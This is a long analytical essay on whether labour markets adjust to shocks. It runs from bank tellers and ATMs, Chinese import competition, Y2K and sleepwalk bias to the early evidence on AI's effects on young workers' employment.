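American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and these took over much of the tellers' work. James Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

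On these averages, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with about 1,860. The new branches made up for about 80 percent of the jobs that the machines had removed. Nationally, the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Banks also opened new branches because Congress had made it easier in 1994 to expand across state lines. Tellers came to spend less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

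The number of tellers was already falling when Bessen's article appeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 tellers in 2008, 520,000 in 2014 and roughly 350,000 in 2023. Banks had closed about a fifth of their branches since 2009, and the remaining branches had fewer tellers on average. Cash machines had encouraged banks to open more branches by making them cheaper, but customers could now pay bills and deposit cheques by phone, so they had less reason to visit a branch.

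AI that helps a radiologist read faster is like the cash machine, because it lowers the cost of a service that still needs a radiologist. AI that reads scans alone would be more like the phone. A doctor who starts training in 2026 will probably want to work until about 2060, which leaves plenty of time for both kinds of AI to affect the job.

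## Chinese imports and US workers: an adjustment that did not come

For decades, new bank branches replaced most of the teller jobs that cash machines removed. Nothing similar happened for American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports after 2000, although many economists had expected other employers to hire them. Trade rather than a machine displaced these workers, but a furniture maker in North Carolina was in much the same position as a handloom weaver in 1820, because someone else could now supply the product for less.

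### What economists expected

In April 2000 Congress was preparing to vote on permanent normal trade relations with China, which would guarantee Chinese goods the low tariffs that the president had been renewing each year. In an open letter, 149 economists, including Robert Solow, Robert Lucas and 11 other Nobel laureates, supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) (USINFO, *U.S. Economists Sign Letter Supporting China's WTO Entry*, 2000). They expected "new opportunities for American businesses, farmers, and workers" and mentioned no losers. Solow acknowledged some when he presented the letter, saying that opening up trade always hurts a small number of people "appreciably", but that the gains to everyone else add up to far more (White House, *Press Briefing*, 2000).

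Official estimates of the effect were small. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) concluded that the short-term effects would be "positive, but minor". In *The Case for Permanent Normal Trade Relations with China*, the Committee for Economic Development quoted this conclusion and added that the pressure to adjust "should not be overestimated", because Chinese goods would mostly replace goods from other Asian countries. In *American Access to China's Market*, Hufbauer and Rosen (2000) used the Commission's calculations to estimate that US imports from China would grow by $4.7 billion and exports to China by $5.4 billion.

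Imports from China rose from $122 billion in 2000 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 prices, while exports to China rose from $23 billion to $57 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to Hufbauer and Rosen, who were estimating only the growth that WTO entry would cause. But anyone who used their figure to predict how much new competition American factories would face underestimated it by a factor of more than forty.

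Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in *Trade and Jobs* (2004) that in the long run "the workings of a competitive labor market" would provide enough jobs for the labour force. He calculated that imports caused about 310,000 of some 15 million job losses a year, or 2 percent. Jaffee, in *Globalization, Offshoring, and Economic Convergence*, says economists generally shared this confidence. In the trade models of the time, workers moved between industries and regions, so a local shock would spread thinly across the country.

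The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, was one dissenter. It expected growing trade deficits to "severely depress" factory employment and eliminate another 817,000 jobs over ten years. Hufbauer and Rosen called the calculation absurd. It had serious faults, since it extrapolated a one-time change in trade over a decade and multiplied the deficit by a fixed number of jobs per billion dollars, but the result was closer to what happened than their forecast.

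### Comparing factory towns

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They then shared out the national growth in Chinese imports among the zones, according to where Americans already made the same goods. For each industry they calculated

zone's share of the industry's US jobs × growth in US imports from China in that industry,

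added up the results, and divided by the number of workers in the zone. Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $4 billion, and a zone with 100,000 workers has 5 percent of the country's furniture jobs. Its share of the increase is $200 million, or $2,000 per worker. A zone that makes aircraft gets almost nothing. Autor and his colleagues also adjusted for the size of each zone's manufacturing sector, so they were mostly comparing factory towns with other factory towns that made different things.

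Imports also grow when Americans buy more of everything, and then American factories do well too. Hufbauer and Rosen had relied on this pattern when they pointed out that manufacturing output and the trade deficit tend to rise together. To remove the effect of US demand, Autor and his colleagues used only the import growth they could predict from China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture starts selling better in all of them at once, the cause is probably in China. This correction makes the estimated loss of factory jobs 3.5 times as large, though about a quarter of the difference comes from fixing measurement errors.

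They also checked whether the exposed zones had already been declining in the 1970s and 1980s, and found no consistent sign of it. They couldn't rule out that new technology was hurting the same industries in every rich country, which would produce a similar pattern. But China's reforms and its very fast productivity growth make Chinese imports the more likely cause.

These are their main estimates for 1990 to 2007:

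| In a zone with $1,000 more imports per worker over ten years | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age adults with factory jobs | −0.60 points |
| Share with other jobs | −0.18 points (could be chance) |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly earnings | −0.8% |
| Working-age population | −0.05% (could be chance) |

For scale, exposure in the median zone grew at a rate of $2,110 per worker per decade after 2000. The share of people with other jobs should have risen if displaced workers had found work nearby, and the population should have fallen if they had moved away. The population estimate is imprecise, so some people may well have left, but not enough to prevent a rise in local joblessness. Pay outside manufacturing also fell by about 0.8 percent, probably because laid-off factory workers spent less in local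 shops and competed for the same jobs. Employment fell by 1.11 points among people who had never been to college and by 0.42 points among the rest.

### Places recovered, but most workers did not

The growth of Chinese competition levelled off in about 2010, which gave the labour market time to adjust. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019.

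In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) then used records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The records let them separate what happened to a commuting zone from what happened to the people who had worked there. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

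| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (points) | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their adults were working. For a town that started with 1,000 working-age adults, 750 of them employed, the estimates imply 21 more jobs by 2019 than in a similar town with less exposure, but an employment rate of 74 percent instead of 75. Both can be true if the town also has about 42 more working-age adults.

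Most of the new jobs were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and they generally paid less than the factories had. Young adults and immigrants in their first American jobs took nearly all of them. The former factory workers were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or to take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move to another zone. On average, their earnings never fully recovered.

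The local recovery is less certain than the workers' losses. When Autor and his colleagues adjust for earlier population trends, their estimate of growth in the working-age population falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, and the 2021 study had found little change in population. The researchers also left out Silicon Valley, which faced heavy Chinese competition in computer hardware but added many well-paid jobs in other industries. If the recovery is real, anyone who counted jobs in 2019 would conclude that the optimists of 2000 had been right.

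### Gains to everyone else

The most important criticism, made in AEI's *You Autor Know*, is that these studies compare places with each other and don't measure the effect on the country. Suppose employment ends up four points lower in an exposed town than in an unexposed one. The exposed town may have lost four points while the other stayed the same, or it may have lost one while the other gained three. The comparison also misses benefits that both towns share, such as cheaper parts and lower prices. Autor and his colleagues acknowledge this. MIT's *Q&A* puts the total at 2.4 million American jobs lost by 2011, but such a national figure requires an extra assumption about what happened in the least exposed places.

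Estimates of China's share in the decline of American manufacturing vary widely. The 2013 study gives 44 percent for 1990 to 2007 counting all import growth, or 21 percent counting only the growth that came from changes in China. The 2021 study gives 55 percent for 2000 to 2019. In a comment on the 2021 study, Bertrand (2021) questions how much of the national decline the imports can explain, but accepts that they may have done lasting damage to some communities.

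Economists have also argued over the statistics. The method works if the growth of Chinese imports in an industry is unrelated to other things that were hurting the same industry, and tests have mostly supported this assumption. Towns with similar industries suffer similar shocks even when they are far apart, so treating them as independent evidence can make the estimates look more precise than they are.

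The country as a whole may well have gained. In a model of the US economy by Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro, Chinese competition removed about 550,000 factory jobs from 2000 to 2007 but left the country better off overall. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that nothing in the 2021 paper contradicts the view that free trade raises GDP. But the size and distribution of the gains in such models depend partly on how readily workers move, and the 2025 results fit best with models in which people rarely move and stay jobless for longer. Even with generous estimates of how much consumers gained from lower prices, Autor and colleagues calculate that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones.

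Other countries benefited more from the export jobs that Solow expected. Germany and Switzerland greatly increased their exports to China and lost fewer factory jobs. Japanese regions whose industries faced more Chinese imports even gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheaper parts. American exports to China grew by only about a sixth as much as imports from China did.

### Why the workers stayed where they were

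Bernanke's 2 percent was a national average, but the losses were concentrated. More than 90 percent of the factory jobs lost in exposed zones were in the third of manufacturing that competed most directly with China, such as textiles, furniture, toys and electronics. When a town's main industry shrinks, its other employers lose customers, so they are less able to hire.

Few of the displaced workers moved away. People without a college education are less likely to leave after a local downturn, and many people in manufacturing regions were born in the state where they live. Moving is also expensive, especially for someone who has just lost a job.

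The winners did little to compensate the losers. The main federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, offered training and temporary income support. By Bernanke's figures, it spent $551 million in 2003, or roughly $2,650 for each of the approximately 208,000 workers certified that year. He also cited a finding that workers displaced by imports earned about 13 percent less in their next jobs, which is a loss of $3,900 a year for someone who used to earn $30,000.

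In the exposed zones, disability insurance payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, and about one in ten people who lost work ended up receiving them. Most people who start receiving disability benefits keep them until they retire or die, so the programme replaced some of the lost income, but few recipients returned to work.

The national unemployment rate showed little of this. It counts only people who are looking for work, and about 70 percent of the additional people without jobs in the exposed zones were not looking. The rate was 5.6 percent when Bernanke gave his speech and averaged 4.6 percent in 2007, but this decline supports him less than it seems to.

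Krugman (2019), in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, calls it "a major mistake" that he and others studied broad classes of workers and neglected particular industries and towns. In partial defence, he says that nobody in the mid-1990s could have foreseen how fast trade and the trade deficit would grow. That is a good excuse for underestimating the number of jobs at risk, but not for expecting the workers to recover, because by 2000 there was already good evidence that people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs often earn less permanently. Bernanke said that only about two-thirds of displaced workers found new jobs within three years. He used the figure to argue for more retraining, but still expected most of the adjustment to come from the labour market.

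## What decides whether an adjustment arrives

Prices, firms, workers or governments responded in all five historical cases, but at very different speeds, and the response often helped people other than those who had lost out. Bank tellers and radiologists have separate rows in the table because the offset for tellers has already ended.

| Case | Mechanism | Adjustment | Who had to act | How long it took | Who was left out |
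|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | Machines spin and weave more cheaply | New industries hire people, and wages rise | Owners of capital, later Parliament and unions | 30 years or more | Hand spinners and weavers |
| 1960s automation | Machines raise output per hour | Demand grows enough to employ people elsewhere | Mainly the US government | About 5 years | Coal towns, farmworkers, many Black workers |
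| Computers | Computers let people produce more | Firms reorganise around them | Managers | More than 20 years | Firms that bought computers but didn't reorganise |
| Radiologists | Software reads scans | More scans, and more time for other tasks | Doctors, hospitals, regulators | Too early to tell, as AI does little of the reading | Nobody yet |
| Bank tellers | Machines hand out cash | Banks open more branches | Banks | Little delay, but it ran out by about 2010 | Tellers since then |
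| Chinese imports | Cheaper goods replace American ones | Displaced workers find other jobs | Workers, local employers, Congress | Nearly 20 years for towns | Most of the former factory workers |

Banks responded quickly because cheaper branches made expansion profitable. The weavers and factory workers had to adjust at their own expense, by moving, retraining or accepting lower wages, and many never managed to. But the prospect of profit doesn't guarantee a quick response, since firms stood to gain from reorganising around computers and still took decades to do it.

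It isn't clear that people in any of these cases responded because someone had predicted trouble. Forecasts of disaster are different, because they give anyone who believes them a reason to prevent the disaster.

### Sleepwalk bias

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argues that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome, a mistake Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run out of resources. Matthew Barnett has since applied the idea to AI.

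He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters switch between forecasts and warnings. Some may do this on purpose. Everyone expects people to take some action, so the warning "there will be a disaster unless we act" is less alarming than the forecast "there will probably be a disaster".

After readers commented on the post, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

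- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't tell whether it will happen, or can't easily see it coming, as with the 2008 financial crisis.
- They can see it, but other concerns feel more urgent, especially to voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, as in 1914, or each party waits for the others to pay, as with climate change.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

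One commenter listed four disasters in which people wrongly trusted someone else to act. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Hitler's generals could have tried to talk him out of invading the Soviet Union. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Traders before 2008 assumed that central banks had recessions under control. Schubert replied that sleepwalking does happen, and that he had claimed only that people expect it more often than it occurs.

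That is a claim about frequency, so examples on either side can't settle it. Another commenter pointed out that settling it would take a representative sample of predictions, which would be hard to collect. More usefully, Schubert suggests that forecasters don't distinguish enough between situations. If they assume roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, they will be too gloomy about some dangers and too hopeful about others, so each danger needs its own estimate of how people will respond.

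An accurate forecast of a disaster usually exists even if the forecast itself changes the risk. A reader pointed this out in response to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which calls the apparent impossibility of such a forecast a paradox. Suppose the true risk is 60 percent minus half of whatever risk the forecaster announces. If she announces 60 percent, people take precautions and the risk falls to 30 percent. If she announces 10 percent, they relax and the risk is 55 percent. If she announces 40 percent, the risk is 40 percent, so her forecast is accurate. Such a forecast exists whenever the true risk changes smoothly with the announced one. The post recommends a simpler solution, which is to publish one probability assuming the world doesn't respond and another assuming it does.

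### The year-2000 bug

The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, is a common example of a disaster that people prevented because they had heard the warnings. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer really could mistake 2000 for 1900. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes a bank that was installing such software in 1986. Anderson's boss there worked out that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the new millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary current accounts. The bank installed the software anyway and later had to spend a huge sum on repairs.

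In July 1998 Anderson, by then a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as power cuts lasting more than two days. He gave 15 percent to lesser but significant disruption, 60 percent to indirect harm from business failures abroad, and 20 percent to no measurable economic damage. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, later said he had believed in early 1998 that without further work "the world as we knew it would end".

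Much more work followed. The United States spent about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). In the first weeks of 2000, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite worked poorly. Hundreds of faults were reported, but none caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary.

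The economist John Quiggin disagreed, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had little trouble. In November 1999 a British group, Taskforce 2000, had advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year, but little went wrong there. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance and fixed other faults as they appeared.

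He also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But there were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000. This is a good argument against spending more in late 1999, but a much weaker one against the earlier repairs, which may be why nothing critical had failed.

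### Did the unprepared do just as well?

Some countries that seemed unprepared for Y2K had done more than critics thought. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) reports Gartner's correction that the £1.6 million critics cited for Italy covered only the running costs of the national coordination office. Italian businesses and government departments had spent billions. Russia, however, had spent far less than Britain.

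Late starters also paid less. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had helped to set up, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and only a few pennies later, once programmers had good automated tools. At three cents a line, repairing an accounting program with 300,000 lines would cost about $9,000, down from at least $300,000. Late starters could also skip testing equipment that others had already found safe. The Conversation adds that software suppliers distributed their patches worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing. Some organisations simply set their clocks back.

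Quiggin replies that if this worked for Italy, Australia should have done the same. He is probably right about any one country. But if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools or tested the equipment in time, so Italy's experience isn't evidence that the whole world could safely have waited. The large differences in spending are still hard to justify. Even after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country, the Center's spending index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden.

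The defenders' case is weakest for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs don't explain the difference, because the chips had never been so vulnerable. Anderson found something similar when he surveyed the 150-plus departments, institutes and colleges of Cambridge University. In December 1999, he reported that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously disrupted the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. He concluded that the average small business owner who was doing nothing was behaving quite rationally.

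Y2K was therefore probably a warning that people heeded for large, old financial systems, and mostly a false alarm for chips and small firms. It is uncertain how much money was wasted. According to Computerworld, the research firm IDC estimated that organisations had overspent by about $70 billion, just over a fifth of the $320 billion it estimated was spent worldwide. Quiggin would put the share much higher. He points out that a manager who advised waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who overspent could credit the spending for a quiet New Year. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, he says that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits, and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

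Y2K was also an unusually easy problem by Schubert's criteria. Everyone knew the date, programmers knew how to fix the code, and each company protected itself by repairing its own systems. The success of that effort is weak evidence that people will deal with dangers that have no deadline and no known solution.

### Planning an adjustment

Governments and companies can act to bring about an adjustment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask how society could reduce the harm from AI, taking as given which systems exist and who can use them. They distinguish three kinds of response. Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

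Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff to steal its files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It can train staff to recognise such emails, which is defence. It can also keep some false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files, which is a remedy. Retraining for Americans who had lost their jobs to Chinese imports was also a remedy, though a small one.

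Bernardi and colleagues offer these categories to help people think of possible responses, and make no claims about how well any would work. Their explanation of why adaptation fails is more useful to a forecaster. Someone has to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check the results. Weak institutions, poor international coordination or a lack of shared understanding can stop this process. Action against smoking, for example, took decades after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues expect adapting to AI to be harder because it changes quickly, its role in harm is often indirect, and some damage could be permanent even if it goes unchecked only briefly.

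### Five questions about the response

The historical cases, Schubert's list and Y2K suggest five questions for anyone who wants to know whether an adjustment will arrive in time.

1. *Does someone gain by adjusting?* It has to be someone who is able to act. Companies that ignored Y2K risked lawsuits as well as lost business. Americans who bought cheaper Chinese goods had little reason to compensate the workers who lost their jobs, so help for those workers depended on Congress.

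2. *Can they act faster than the harm spreads?* Suppose 10,000 people in a region lose their jobs each year, and a quarter of those out of work find new ones each year. The number out of work will settle at 40,000, where as many people leave the group as join it. If job losses double while hiring stays equally slow, it will settle at 80,000. Bessen's formula for jobs ignores this problem because it compares employment before and after a change and leaves out the time in between.

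3. *Is the harm visible before it is irreversible?* Software that calculated future dates began to fail before 2000, which gave programmers an early sign of trouble. The national unemployment rate gave almost no sign of what was happening in American factory towns. A late response can still help if the harm is reversible. Action against smoking came decades late but still helped later generations. If the harm is permanent, people get only one chance.

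4. *Does the mechanism weaken those who must adjust?* This is missing from Schubert's list, but it explains much of the trouble in weaving and in the factory towns. The weavers' pay collapsed just when they needed money to start again, and employers who might have hired laid-off factory workers were losing customers. With Y2K the opposite happened, as better software made the repairs cheaper.

5. *Can the adjustment run out?* Banks eventually stopped opening branches, and people eventually had enough cotton cloth. Some Y2K repairs also had an expiry date. Many programmers kept the two-digit years and added a rule about which century they belonged to. If the rule puts every number below 30 in the 2000s, the program reads 29 as 2029 but 30 as 1930, and someone will have to fix it again before 2030.

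A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A government may have strong reasons to act and still be too slow, or act quickly with a measure that works for only ten years. The answers can also differ between groups, as they did for the factory towns and the people who had worked in them.

### What a handful of cases can't show

These questions fit the cases partly because the cases suggested them. A real test would apply them to forecasts whose results are still unknown. The sample is also small and hand-picked, and most of the cases are famous because someone well known was wrong. A forecaster who ignores every adjustment and is right attracts less attention, so we can't tell from these cases how often that happens.

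The historical record also can't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to look back on it. Imagine 100 worlds that each face ten successive threats, each with a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity. About 60 worlds will survive all ten (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). Historians in those worlds will find that people escaped every time, as they would if the threats had been harmless. A perfect record of survival is therefore poor evidence that people reliably prevent such disasters. Wars, famines and financial crises are more informative because they leave survivors, and people have often failed to prevent them.

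Systematic studies help a little. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Dialogue Earth reports that the researchers accepted only four of them as false alarms. About a third showed evidence of a real risk, and another third were still unresolved. Critics objected that the researchers had counted some risks as real although nobody had shown any harm. The sample also contains only disputed cases, so even if the count is right, it doesn't mean that only one warning in 22 is false. The European Environment Agency's collections of case studies have the opposite bias, because the Agency was looking for lessons from early warnings. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that most of those cases are early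 warnings that nobody acted on.

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of many old AI predictions to see whether the field had always promised too much. Some early researchers were far too optimistic, but about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from three groups of people, so we shouldn't count them as many independent failures. The forecasts are also mostly about when machines would match human intelligence, so we can't use them to estimate how often society adjusts in time.

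Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated some of the failures. They often quote Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Simon was wrong about the machines, but the people who quote him usually leave out what he said in the same passage about how employment would adjust. He predicted that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings and services that customers want face to face.

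## AI and mass unemployment

Simon expected people to keep working alongside machines that can do any job. Anyone who forecasts mass unemployment from AI has to explain why that won't happen, but few forecasters do. "The Future of Employment," the best-known estimate of how many jobs could be automated, doesn't predict unemployment.

### What the forecasters predicted

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much each one needs abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They gave only a vague date, perhaps a decade or two away. They estimated what machines would be technically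 able to do, not how many jobs employers would automate.

The 47 percent figure is therefore an estimate of the direct effect and leaves out every adjustment. American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2023 than in 2013. That growth would refute a forecast of mass unemployment, but not an estimate of what machines could do. Many readers had taken the figure for a forecast of lost jobs by the time Osborne and Frey (2018) returned to it in *Automation and the future of work*.

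In May 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He also said he wanted to warn people so that governments would prepare. Because "could" doesn't specify a probability, he could still say the higher figure had been possible if unemployment is 5 percent in 2030.

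Amodei has also changed his wording since. In January 2026 he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of those jobs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which does not necessarily mean eliminating them. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his later statements. In May he said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

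The two halves of the 2025 forecast don't fit together very well. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of employment in the payroll sample behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), and about 57 percent of them are in the occupations most exposed to AI. If half of those exposed workers lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by about two points, to roughly 6 percent. Plenty of entry-level workers are older than 25, but for unemployment to reach 10 percent, the exposed entry-level group would have to be about three times as large as this one, or the losses would have to spread well beyond entry-level jobs.

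### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most direct evidence so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

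Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers were laid off. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 percent. Employers hired fewer young people, but young workers also left or lost their jobs at a lower rate. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers appears mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks over to AI, not where they use it to help with their own work. That is a good reason to suspect AI, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously affect those occupations more than others.

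Critics have mostly attacked the timing. In a reply published by the Washington think tank EIG (2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet note that job vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. When employers stop hiring, employment keeps falling for a while because people who leave aren't replaced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They add that by November 2022 the exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. This is a convincing reply to the claim that the 2022 hiring slowdown explains the whole decline, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

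The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own calculations, and most of the gap between more and less exposed occupations remained. Education made far more difference. The table shows how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

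| Adjusted for | Firms tracked since 2018 (points) | Firms tracked since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

By the usual statistical standard, every figure in the last two rows could be due to chance. Graduates do most of the work that language models are good at, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. But it may also reveal a slump in graduate hiring that has little to do with AI, and these data can't separate the two.

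Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in government data and compared it with earlier downturns. Young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to older workers and to other industries. It had fallen by 15 to 18 percent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when there was no generative AI. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time they did not. In the household survey that the government uses to measure unemployment, the relative fall was about 12 percent, but it almost disappeared when Meng and Chen gave every occupation in every state equal weight.

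If AI is responsible, firms that use it should have cut junior hiring more than firms that don't. The Stanford lab's review of other research describes a study of American résumés that found this and a Danish study that did not. Young Danish workers in exposed occupations also lost ground, but equally in firms that encouraged the use of AI and firms that didn't. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports fewer permanent hires of young people in exposed occupations in France, but also fewer terminations, and no clear difference in total employment at firms that use AI heavily. The Danish result weakens the case that AI is responsible, although a firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI later.

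A Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That now seems a little too cautious. Young people are clearly having more trouble getting into these occupations, and AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody has a credible estimate of how much it contributes.

### Why the national figures have hardly moved

US unemployment was 4.1 percent in July 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. An earlier national study, EIG (2025), used five measures of exposure and found that unemployment had risen by 0.30 points among the most exposed workers and by more among the least exposed. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reported no systematic increase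 in unemployment among highly exposed workers. The company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found the same with newer data in July and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

By contrast, the newest study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Cleveland Fed, November 2026), finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. These workers are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing jobs faster than before.

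Slower hiring can raise unemployment a good deal without a wave of layoffs. If 1 percent of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and 25 percent of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at about 3.8 percent (1 ÷ 26). If only 20 percent find one, it settles at 4.8 percent. For slower hiring alone to produce Amodei's 10 percent unemployment, the share of the unemployed who find a job each month would have to fall to 9 percent. The Dallas Fed reports that among young workers in the most exposed occupations, the job-finding rate fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023.

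The Dallas Fed also explains how national figures can fail to show the problem. The official survey records an unemployed person's occupation as the last job they held. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but has only worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker, and one who has never worked has no occupation at all. Unemployment rates by occupation can therefore look reassuring even if AI has closed off the jobs graduates hoped to get.

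Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid this by looking at all graduates aged 22 to 25 who have left education, whatever job they last held. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two points higher from June to August. They found no significant increase in unemployment over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by almost two points, but there was still no significant increase. Recent graduates are a small group in the survey, so a modest increase could easily not be statistically significant. KPMG reported that in June the unemployment gap between new graduates and everyone else was the widest since the early 2010s, though it attributed this mainly to firms doing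 little hiring or firing.

Workers report more gains than losses from AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Those are roughly 38, 75 and 113 people, and most of them can only guess at their employers' reasons. Because it covers only workers, the survey also leaves out the graduates nobody hired, who are the main subject of this debate.

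### What comparative advantage guarantees

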